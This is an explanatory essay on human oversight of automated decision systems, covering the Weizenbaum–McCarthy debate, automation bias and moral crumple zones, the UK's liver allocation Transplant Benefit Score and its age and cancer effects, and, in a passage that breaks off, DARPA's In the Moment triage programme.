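# Human oversight of automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing

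## What these systems decide and what human oversight means

Benefit agencies, hospitals, courts and insurers use computer programs to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions that staff usually follow. These programs are automated decision systems, whether they use fixed rules, a statistical model fitted to past cases, or a language model of the kind behind chatbots. Human oversight means people watch the system and step in when it goes wrong.

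In an invented but ordinary case, a woman who cleans offices claims help with her rent. The agency's program compares the income on her form with the income her employer reported to the tax office, finds a gap of several hundred pounds, and is about to refuse the claim. The gap exists only because the employer reported two months' wages in one month. She has written in the box for further information that she is behind with the rent and frightened of losing the flat. A caseworker will see the refusal on a screen, with one button to confirm it and another to change it.

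The woman is the affected person, whose life the decision changes. The caseworker is the reviewer, who has the job of checking the system's outputs and can, at least formally, change them.

### What a system can weigh

Here, a system weighs something if a change in it could change the output. The program weighs the income gap. If it would still have refused her with the box left empty, it does not weigh what she wrote there.

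Decisions like this one involve welfare, feelings and deliberative judgement. Welfare covers health, income and safety, and here it means whether she can pay for somewhere to live. Feelings include distress, fear and dignity. Deliberative judgement is the weighing of reasons when there is no agreed right answer. Two conscientious caseworkers could read the whole file and still disagree about whether the agency should pay her for a month while it sorts out the discrepancy, at the risk of paying someone with no entitlement.

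Any of this can enter a system through its target variable, the measurable quantity that the system predicts or maximises. Suppose the agency builds its program to predict the chance of overpaying a claimant. That number doesn't include the harm of a wrong refusal, so the program could predict overpayment perfectly and still leave people homeless. Whoever chooses the target makes a moral choice, usually long before any particular claimant applies.

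Another route is to read a signal from text or behaviour. A language model could pick out the sentence about the flat and flag the claim as urgent. The flag is patchy evidence of fear, because a claimant who writes stiffly or in a second language may not trigger it. Someone also has to decide what the flag does. It might move the claim up the queue or just sit in a log that nobody opens.

The remaining approach is to imitate caseworkers. The agency collects thousands of their past decisions and fits a model that gives the answer they would probably have given. This is the obvious way to automate deliberative judgement, since nobody can write it down as a formula. The model learns the caseworkers' habits along with their good sense, and the records of their decisions seldom include the reasons.

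### Weizenbaum's objection, and the reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the classic argument against letting programs make such judgements in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple chatbot whose best-known script parodied a psychotherapist. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it, as Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation*. In his book, Weizenbaum granted that computers could produce judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, some of them correct, but on grounds that no human being should accept. He concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*).

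Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to an argument with two premises. The first is that it is wrong to cause others to treat people as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot capture some parts of human experience. The conclusion is that we should not give computers tasks that require understanding people and empathizing with them.

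More capable machines do not by themselves refute this. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. He claimed that this intelligence would remain alien in some human affairs because a computer does not learn about the world by growing up as a person in it. For example, he opposed machine psychotherapy because he feared it would lead patients to see themselves as objects, and he compared any "cure" it achieved to those of prefrontal lobotomy.

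John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was not persuaded. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he pointed to people without sight, hearing or speech, who come to understand the world much as others do despite a very different experience of it. He thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature, but asked why it would be immoral if researchers tested the program for efficacy and side effects, as medicine does with treatments. He also said that when a program gives bad answers, the fault lies in the assumptions somebody put into it. Buchanan worried instead about the "whole person" premise, because we sometimes want institutions to treat us as anonymous, as when we vote. This is partly true of a benefits office too, since few claimants want an official to form a view of their character.

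Buchanan also noticed that Weizenbaum's position, taken to its extreme, ranks the worst human decision makers above the best possible program. Much of the modern reply starts from this point. In *Governing by Algorithm*, Sunstein (2022) argues that human officials are both biased and "noisy", meaning that their judgements vary when they should not. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein, explains that bias and noise add separately to error. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance.

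Suppose a disabled man needs ten hours of home care a week, and three assessors separately award him six, eight and thirteen. Their average is nine, so the bias is one hour. The squared errors are 16, 4 and 9, which average about 9.7, and noise, the variation between the assessors, accounts for 8.7 of that. A program that always awarded nine hours would cut the average squared error to 1. One that always awarded six would also have no noise, but its squared error would be 16, higher than the assessors' average. Consistency helps only when the consistent answer is near the right one. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination through their inputs or what people ask them to predict. His claim that they eliminate noise fits a fixed formula better than a language model, which may give the same claimant different answers on different days.

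This reply seriously weakens any general preference for human judgement. But greater accuracy does not answer Weizenbaum's 1972 point, quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, that if no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis on which to challenge it. People could answer it if they had the power to change the output and a duty to explain it. Buchanan found a practical standard of this sort in the book itself, where the competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them.

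### In, on and over the loop

The usual terms for human oversight describe the person's position relative to a "loop". A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop watches the system decide and can step in. A human over the loop sets the goals and checks the results in aggregate, for instance whether most people refused have irregular wages. The European Commission's ethics guidelines use the term "human-in-command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains as ultimate human authority over the system.

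Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop" by the person's causal role. A caseworker is in the loop if a refusal letter goes out only after she clicks, however mechanically she does so, and on the loop if it goes out at midnight unless she objects.

*AI and Human Oversight* reserves on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems, which suggests that keeping a person in the loop is safer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight at all. The second view is more convincing because a compulsory click shows only that someone clicked, not that they reviewed the output.

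*Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes the whole vocabulary more harshly. "Human in the loop" has a literal meaning in robotics, where sensors report the effect of each action back to the controller, and an engineer can extend that loop to include a person. Decision systems mostly lack this feedback. If a benefits program refuses a woman's claim and she loses her flat, the program receives no data about it, and her caseworker doesn't find out unless someone checks.

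It is useful to describe human oversight by what people can do about a decision. In an override, a reviewer replaces or disregards the system's output. Escalation passes a case from the system to a person because the system's output is uncertain or the stakes are high. An appeal lets the affected person have the decision reviewed. After-the-fact accountability requires identifiable people to explain and justify what happened.

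An override requires a reviewer who notices the error, and escalation requires a system that can detect when its output is uncertain. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, discusses a case almost identical to the rent claim. It says a welfare system should alert a human operator when income records conflict with declared income, and transfer control when necessary. It also warns against assuming that this will happen. A program can register high uncertainty and still continue if nobody built a way for it to stop, and a program that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer won't escalate it. Appeals depend on the claimant, who has to understand the letter and find the energy to fight it while looking for somewhere to live.

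Accountability depends on records. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) suggests logging what an operator could see when approving a decision, as well as the decision itself. Without such logs, investigators could find out that a caseworker confirmed a refusal, but not that her screen showed only the word "mismatch".

More than one person does this work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight checks single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to a redesign, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. The caseworker might correct one claimant's wrongful refusal, while someone with access to all the refusals could find that double-reported wages are causing hundreds of them.

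### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They derive four conditions from this purpose, all of which must hold for a reviewer to do any good.

The reviewer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work, such as a stop button that does nothing. Committees can also lack this power. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

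The reviewer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and how to avert it. The caseworker needs to see the actual wage entries and know that employers sometimes report two months' wages together.

Self-control, the third condition, is the freedom to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

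Finally, the reviewer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. In the extreme case, a reviewer is malicious, but a conflict of roles is probably a more common problem. For example, a caseworker whose manager counts cleared files has a reason to press "confirm" regardless of the claim's merits.

Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They deliberately leave words like "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing an admissions office, and they do not say how much effectiveness is enough. Their conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why a particular reviewer cannot succeed than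 for predicting how many errors a well-placed one will catch, which requires measurement. Measurement also matters in law, because the European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

Even a reviewer with time and authority may accept a system's output without enough independent checking, a tendency called automation bias. Sterz and colleagues quote a standard definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

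Laziness only partly explains automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Suppose 98 of every 100 refusals are correct and a caseworker reviews 40 a day. On average she sees fewer than one wrong refusal a day, and each week in which she finds none makes checking seem more like a waste of time. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. Psychologists call the result "learned carelessness".

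Wrong suggestions from an automated system can mislead even experienced reviewers. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

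One remedy is to have reviewers form their own view of a case before they see the output, so that it cannot anchor them, but this takes longer. Holding reviewers to account may sharpen their attention, but Sterz and colleagues note that it can backfire. A caseworker who has to file a report for every override, but not for a confirmation, may confirm a doubtful refusal. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs.

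When a reviewer misses something, they may take the blame for a system they had limited control over. Elish (2019) found this pattern in several well-known accidents and named it in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. But the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the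 operators made errors, but she objects to accounts that consider only the people in the control room.

Human operators are still blamed when automated systems fail, as they were in the control rooms of the 1970s. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) observes that after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. The same paper describes a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) explains that blame falls on the nearest operator because they are often the easiest person to sue and because their failure to intervene is the most visible link in the chain of events.

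The conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues give a rough test of when it is unfair to blame a reviewer. A reviewer who could not change the outcome, or could not have known that it needed changing, was not responsible for it, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. Gaube and colleagues call the underlying design fault an illusion of control, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

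Any argument about whether a system had "a human in the loop" should therefore start with what information the system used and what the human could change. In the rent claim, the program used only the gap between two income figures, not anything the woman wrote. The caseworker's ability to change the result depends on whether her screen shows the wage entries, how many other files are waiting, and what happens to caseworkers who override the program.

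## Britain's liver allocation score, which counts welfare as days of life gained

The UK has fewer donated livers than people who need them. In March 2025, 781 people were on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation. Since March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has used a formula to decide who is first offered many of the livers. The formula counts welfare only as the number of days of life a patient would gain from a transplant over the next five years.

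Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the older system in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre offered them to the patients it judged to need one most. Under the new scheme, a program ranks patients across the country, and no doctor approves the ranking.

### How the score works

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists the order in which patients are offered a liver from an adult donor who has died by brain-stem criteria. Super-urgent patients, who may have only days to live, come first. Some small priority groups follow, such as children with hepatoblastoma (a rare liver cancer) and people who also need another organ.

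If nobody in these groups takes the liver, the program picks one of two lists at random. Nine times in ten it picks the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common form of liver cancer. Otherwise it picks the list for "variant syndromes", conditions that the score does not suit, such as an itch so severe that the patient can't sleep. Patients on the variant list are ranked by waiting time.

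On the main list, the program leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms and calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for the others. The October 2025 policy lists 16 facts about the recipient and six about the donor that the score uses, while *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 and seven. The facts about the recipient include age, kidney support, fluid in the abdomen, blood tests such as bilirubin and sodium, and, for people with cancer, tumour size and number. Those about the donor include age, diabetes and cause of death.

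The developers fitted two statistical models to the records of past patients. One predicts survival without a transplant, the other survival after receiving this particular liver. Each produces a survival curve, which gives the chance that the patient is still alive on each future day. Adding up those chances over five years gives the expected number of days alive in that period. For someone certain to live through the first year, with a 50 per cent chance of being alive on every later day, the sum would be 365 + 0.5 × 1,461, or about 1,096 days. The score is the difference between the two predictions:

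Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both terms count only the next five years, so neither can exceed 1,826 days. The program ranks patients from the highest score down, and the top patient's centre has 45 minutes to accept the liver or let it pass to the next person. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission*, hospitals must report regularly on everyone on the list because the program uses the most recent figures it has.

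### Need, utility and benefit

The scheme's designers could have ranked patients by what its documents call need, utility or benefit, and choosing benefit was a moral decision. Need, or urgency, means how soon a patient will die without a transplant. Utility means how long the patient will live with one. Benefit is the difference between the two. Three invented patients show how differently these goals can rank people.

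| Patient | Expected days without a transplant | Expected days with this liver | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100 | 900 | 800 |
| Ben | 1,000 | 1,700 | 700 |
| Cara | 300 | 1,550 | 1,250 |

A rule based on need gives the liver to Ada, who will die first without a transplant. A rule based on utility gives it to Ben, although he could have waited longest. A rule based on benefit gives it to Cara, and Ada will probably die within months unless another liver becomes available. According to Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues, most countries have traditionally ranked patients by need because survival after a transplant is hard to predict.

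NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group in November 2013 to choose an allocation rule. It asked the group for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. Measuring survival from that day matters because a hospital can have excellent results after surgery while many of its patients die waiting. A year later, the group recommended allocating livers by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared the three goals with the regional system then in use. In the simulation, allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life across the population.

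### Why older patients score higher

In 2024 researchers in Edinburgh published a modelling study that found the score favoured older patients, although a formula that rewards years gained ought to favour the young, who have more years to gain. They used the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed since 2002, combined with synthetic data, to calculate what the score would predict. Patients aged 60 or over were no more ill than those aged 25 to 49. Both groups had a median of 56 on the UK's standard measure of severity, which comes from blood tests.

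| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expected days without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Median expected days with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Difference between these two medians | 1,336 | 712 |
| Median score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the difference between two medians can differ from the median of the individual differences. For example, three patients might live 100, 300 and 500 days without a transplant and 1,500, 1,700 and 1,600 days with one. The medians are 300 and 1,600 days, a difference of 1,300. But the patients gain 1,400, 1,400 and 1,100 days, so the median gain is 1,400.

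Still, the medians show roughly where the gap comes from. The older group's median score is 624 days higher, and 598 of those days come from the prediction of survival without a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant is nearly the same for both groups, at about 87 per cent of the five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures need, although its designers adopted it to take account of survival after a transplant.

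The Edinburgh researchers found that some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer at a severity below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a severity above 60.

The five-year limit has this effect because it leaves out the years in which younger patients would gain most. A liver transplant adds 17 to 22 years of life on average, according to NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre's *Patients better off accepting a ‘poorer quality’ liver* (2024).

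The same calculation can be extended beyond five years, using made-up long-term figures for illustration. Over five years the older group gains 3.66 years and the younger group 1.95. The example assumes that 85 per cent of each group is alive five years after the transplant, which is about the real rate, and that the older survivors then live another seven years on average and the younger ones another twelve. That adds 5.95 years to the older group's gain and 10.2 to the younger group's. Without a transplant, almost none of the older group would have lived past five years, but about 17 per cent of the younger group would have if their risk of death stayed constant. Their extra life averages half a year per patient across the younger group, which must be subtracted from that group's gain.

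The totals are about 9.6 years for the older group and 11.7 for the younger, so the order reverses. Under these assumptions, this happens whenever the younger survivors outlive the older ones by more than about 2.6 years after the fifth anniversary.

Actual long-term data are less dramatic. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who had transplants with people who didn't, over a much longer period. Transplant recipients gained 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 at 30 to 49, 6.3 at 50 to 69 and 3.7 from 70 onwards. The youngest adults gained less than the middle-aged partly because they lived 7.6 years on average even without a transplant. Doctors chose who got the livers, so the groups may differ in other ways, but the figures suggest that a longer horizon would remove most of the older patients' lead without putting the youngest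 adults at the top.

### A warning in 2015

The developers capped survival at five years because they had five years of data. In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group told them that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group added that a long wait deprives younger people of careers and families. It is not clear why the cap remained in 2018, or when NHS Blood and Transplant revised the score in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect was. The developers discussed the cap as a limitation in a 2024 paper but did not mention its effect on younger patients.

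The target variable differs from the real goal. The designers wanted to maximise life gained, but they built a program that maximises life gained before a deadline. Narayanan and colleagues argue that people look for unfairness in the wrong place because official descriptions give so much space to the list of inputs. The list is a poor guide here. It still includes whether the patient is in hospital, although NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight of that factor to zero in May 2023 for everyone without cancer. Nobody could discover the age effect by finding "age" in the list, since the same input could have a quite different effect with a later deadline.

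### Patients with cancer

The score also disadvantaged people with liver cancer. Narayanan and colleagues quote researchers who found that in the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, the score "rarely" allocated livers to patients with cancer. The model of survival without a transplant predicted that a person with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical person without it. This reduced the predicted gain from a transplant and therefore lowered the score.

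The error probably arose because the developers fitted one set of models to data from patients with cancer and another to data from everyone else. If the patients in the cancer records were younger or healthier in other ways, the cancer models would predict long survival. Those predictions might be accurate within the group and still fail when the program compared cancer patients with everyone else. Narayanan and colleagues recall an older model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients had done well in the data because hospitals sent them to intensive care.

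A surgeon who sees one offer at a time is unlikely to notice such a fault, and it is not visible in either model's weights. To find it, someone has to invent a patient, change the diagnosis from no cancer to cancer, and check whether the prediction rises or falls. Outside researchers ran a similar test and published the result years after the scheme began.

On 4 October 2022 NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the weights and the underlying survival curves. In April 2025 seven patient charities were still asking whether the change had worked. PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, published their joint response as *NLOS Review* (2025). Another possible remedy is to fit a single model to patients with and without liver cancer, as *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* does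 for its benefit score.

A reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two of the replies to the critics that transplant specialists published in *The Lancet*. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Qu and Schmelzle noted that MELD, the severity score the critics preferred, also has difficulties with cancer. The first reply may justify making some of these patients wait. But if the cancer's return makes a transplant less worthwhile, the score should reflect that in its prediction of survival with a transplant, not by predicting that cancer lengthens life without one.

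### Has the scheme saved lives?

Critics of the score accept that it has produced a net gain. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues cite early evidence that deaths on the waiting list fell after 2018, while survival after transplants stayed about the same.

The longer record is more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers the scheme up to September 2025. Before the scheme began, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has varied between 6 and 12 per cent. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period, so the bad years do not show that the score failed. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

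The cause of the improvement is also unclear. In 2018 the UK adopted the score and moved from regional to national sharing at the same time, and sharing alone would have helped very ill patients in regions with few livers. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need explain most of the gain. The earlier simulation favours benefit, but it drew on the same registry as the score and cannot show what happened in practice. The evidence is therefore stronger for the 2018 reform as a whole than for subtracting one prediction from the other.

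The charge of age bias has also been overstated. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 through other routes. Those figures disprove the claim as Trivedi put it, but judging whether the ranking was fair would also require knowing how many people of that age were waiting and how ill they were. The website agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients were waiting on average 156 days longer than those over 60.

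### Does prediction build in a utilitarian ethic?

Narayanan and colleagues make a broader objection, which would apply even to a score without a cap. They argue that predictive systems build in utilitarianism, the view that the right decision is the one that produces the most good overall. A national scheme has too many patients for doctors to match livers by hand in the time available, so officials have to write the criteria down. Days of life are easier to put into a formula than what a patient deserves, and no committee wants to decide how many days to deduct for heavy drinking. The formula therefore counts days of life and leaves out what patients deserve, and because it looks scientific, a committee can agree on it without having the moral argument.

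Many patients care about what people deserve. Trivedi said that patients found the age effect particularly unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease or develop it as children, while older people more often develop it through choices such as drinking. Narayanan and colleagues object to leaving this consideration out for convenience, but would accept a utilitarian rule that the public had chosen democratically.

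They are right about the convenience, but "builds in" is too strong, because people still choose how to use the predictions. The British scheme already contains rules that do not maximise days of life. Super-urgent patients with compatible blood groups queue in order of registration. Children get the first chance at part of any liver that surgeons can split. One liver in ten goes to the variant list, where it is offered to the patient who has waited longest. A consistent utilitarian would also object to the five-year cap. A program could instead predict who will die soonest and rank patients by need alone, which many people would defend as fair to the worst off.

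Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues defend using predicted outcomes because ignoring them means more deaths or fewer years of life from the same livers. They doubt that anyone can measure how much a patient deserves a liver. Addiction weakens control over drinking, genes affect who develops liver disease, and death is a harsh penalty for alcohol use. They also observe that a medical input can carry an unintended judgement about behaviour. Hepatitis C, for example, which the current score counts only for patients with liver cancer, is partly a proxy for injecting drugs.

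In an online survey of 172 UK adults, 91.9 per cent of those who considered a purely medical prediction found it acceptable to give a patient lower priority because of it. Only 21.2 per cent of the whole sample wanted the system to count a patient's predicted contribution to society. These results suggest that people can accept ranking by medical outcome without accepting ranking by social worth, though the survey is too small to count as the democratic choice that Narayanan and colleagues want.

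### Days that are barely worth living

The score counts a day of misery on the waiting list as a full day of life. In the charities' joint response, a woman with primary biliary cholangitis, another bile duct disease, describes a constant itch and her fear that doctors would section her before she got a liver. Another patient, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide. None of the 16 recipient factors records such distress, so a patient can become desperate without any change in her score.

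The charities accept that fewer people have died under the scheme, but they want it to count quality of life too. The effect would depend heavily on how the formula did this. A patient with the younger group's median predictions is predicted to live 861 days without a transplant and 1,573 with one, a gain of 712 days. If each day of unbearable itch counts as half a day and the transplant cures the itch, her gain rises to about 1,140 days. But if the same half weight is given to a patient with a permanent disability that a new liver will not change, both predictions halve and the gain falls to 356 days. Narayanan and colleagues warn of this effect on disabled people. A scheme could avoid it by giving extra points for suffering that a transplant would relieve, but someone would still have to decide how many points to give for symptoms such as itch.

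### What a doctor or patient can change

In November 2023, the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who had several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis, and needed a liver. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors did not know the basics of how it worked. No doctor could override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the National Health Service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand it.

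One patient understood the score well enough once she found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. She saw the bias when she entered different ages. Patients can learn how a formula affects them without following the statistics if they can change one input at a time and see how the result changes.

Doctors have some power over individual livers. A surgeon can refuse an offer for the named patient if the liver looks unsuitable, and surgeons do this often enough that one patient received 34 offers. But the centre can't give the refused liver to a sicker patient in the same hospital, because it goes back to the ranking.

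Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped carry a higher risk of failure. The scheme offers these to a centre, which chooses the recipient. In the first 90 months, 2,389 of roughly 6,600 transplants from deceased donors used livers offered to a named patient on the main list, so the score directly placed a little over a third of the livers. A younger patient with a low score may have the best chance of a transplant if a doctor chooses them for one of the others.

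Appeals are possible at an earlier stage, when deciding who joins the list. Since 2011 a National Appeals Panel, with one vote for each of the seven transplant centres, has considered patients who do not meet the standard criteria for joining. Up to 2020 it received 149 appeals and approved 128. Approval puts a patient on the list but gives no special place in the ranking, so it would not have resolved Meredith's complaint. *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*, from the American organ transplant network (OPTN), explains that a transplant programme in the United States can ask a national board for a different severity score if it thinks a patient's score understates the urgency.

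Letting British doctors move their own patients up the list would be a poor substitute for such a board. Every doctor would have a reason to do so, and each time they did, they would take a liver from someone they had never met. Central review at least lets the same people compare the claims.

Most of the oversight in the British scheme comes from the people who control the formula. The Liver Advisory Group recommends the allocation rules to NHS Blood and Transplant, whose managers make the final decision. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, each transplant centre has one vote, a children's representative has another, and the group meets at least twice a year. The terms list no patient members. According to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*, by the end of 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant had recruited "patient partners" to its advisory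 groups and required their attendance for a quorum.

People in this position can correct thousands of rankings at once, as they tried to do for cancer in 2022. They can also suspend the formula, as they did from March to July 2020, when they let centres give livers to any clinically urgent patient because of the pandemic. Their mistakes can affect just as many rankings. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes also introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered how many named patients appeared in the ranking and took eight days to remove. Public pressure can also influence them. In December 2026, The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reported higher priority for children waiting for hearts.

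### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the liver scheme in 2025 and consulted patients as well as doctors. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report dated 29 September 2025, lists the main recommendations. The review committee proposed a simpler score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to the severity measure. It recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, that patients have a way to appeal their priority, and that there be a tool for calculating scores. The committee also wanted to bring cancer and variant patients into a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

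These proposals meet most of the complaints, including Meredith's, but move away from benefit as the goal. That is a smaller loss than it seems if the present score mostly measures need. Whether to drop age from the score is harder to settle. The two age groups in the Edinburgh study had equally severe disease, so dropping age would probably close much of the gap between them. But it would also discard real information if older patients do die sooner at the same severity. Accounting for quality of life would be difficult in practice because the committee found no well-tested tool for measuring it in these patients.

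PSC Support regards the calculator as a precondition for appeals, because people can't contest a score they have never seen. An appeals panel would also need the power to change a patient's place in the ranking, and someone would have to monitor whether patients with the most persistent doctors win their appeals most often.

Implementation was only beginning at the turn of 2026. In November 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported that statisticians were still examining the likely impact of the recommendations. A month later Manas announced that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase. Rowe co-authored the Edinburgh study, so one of the score's critics is now helping to replace it. The draft report also acknowledged that some changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.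 PSC Support has asked that, until the new system is running and has proved fair, centres remain free to choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

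## A US defence experiment in copying a medic's triage judgement

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the military, has a programme called In the Moment that builds software for choices on which experts disagree. The software is designed to copy the priorities of a particular expert, whereas Britain's liver score applies one formula to everyone on the list.

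The programme began with battlefield triage, where a medic with several casualties must decide whom to treat first. In DARPA's announcement, *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), programme manager Matt Turek explained that ordinary testing would not work because developers usually score a system against an answer key, and nobody can write one if two experienced medics would treat different people first.

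Turek borrowed a solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so developers compare a program's line with those of many radiologists. If the program's line falls within their spread, the developers count it as comparable to human performance. The analogy is imperfect because radiologists' lines probably cluster around an organ's real edge, whereas medics' priorities could cluster around a shared prejudice.

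DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim as building algorithms that people trust to decide independently. The contractors Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology develop ways to measure a decision maker's priorities, according to DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023). Another contractor, the software company Kitware, builds decision systems, and Jennifer McVay of the contractor CACI leads the evaluation team.

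### From a medic's answers to a choice

A medic first works through test scenarios that force her to choose between patients or courses of action. Her answers produce a profile, with one number for each of several attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define the four that they tested:

- Merit focus is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
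- Affiliation focus is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far someone would look for more casualties in a mass-casualty incident instead of treating the patients they already have.

The list of attributes has changed. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme's first triage dataset, which had 62 scenarios and six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and sticking to protocol. The choice of attributes limits what the software can copy. For example, the four current attributes might give identical profiles to two medics who differ only in that one always puts children first.

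Next, a language model scores each option, using a procedure that Kitware developed and Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Steerable Pluralism*. The model receives the scenario, all the options, the definition of one attribute and five similar examples with scores. It writes a reason and then scores every option on that attribute from 0 to 1. Presenting the options together makes their scores easier to compare. The system can also repeat the scoring five times and average the results.

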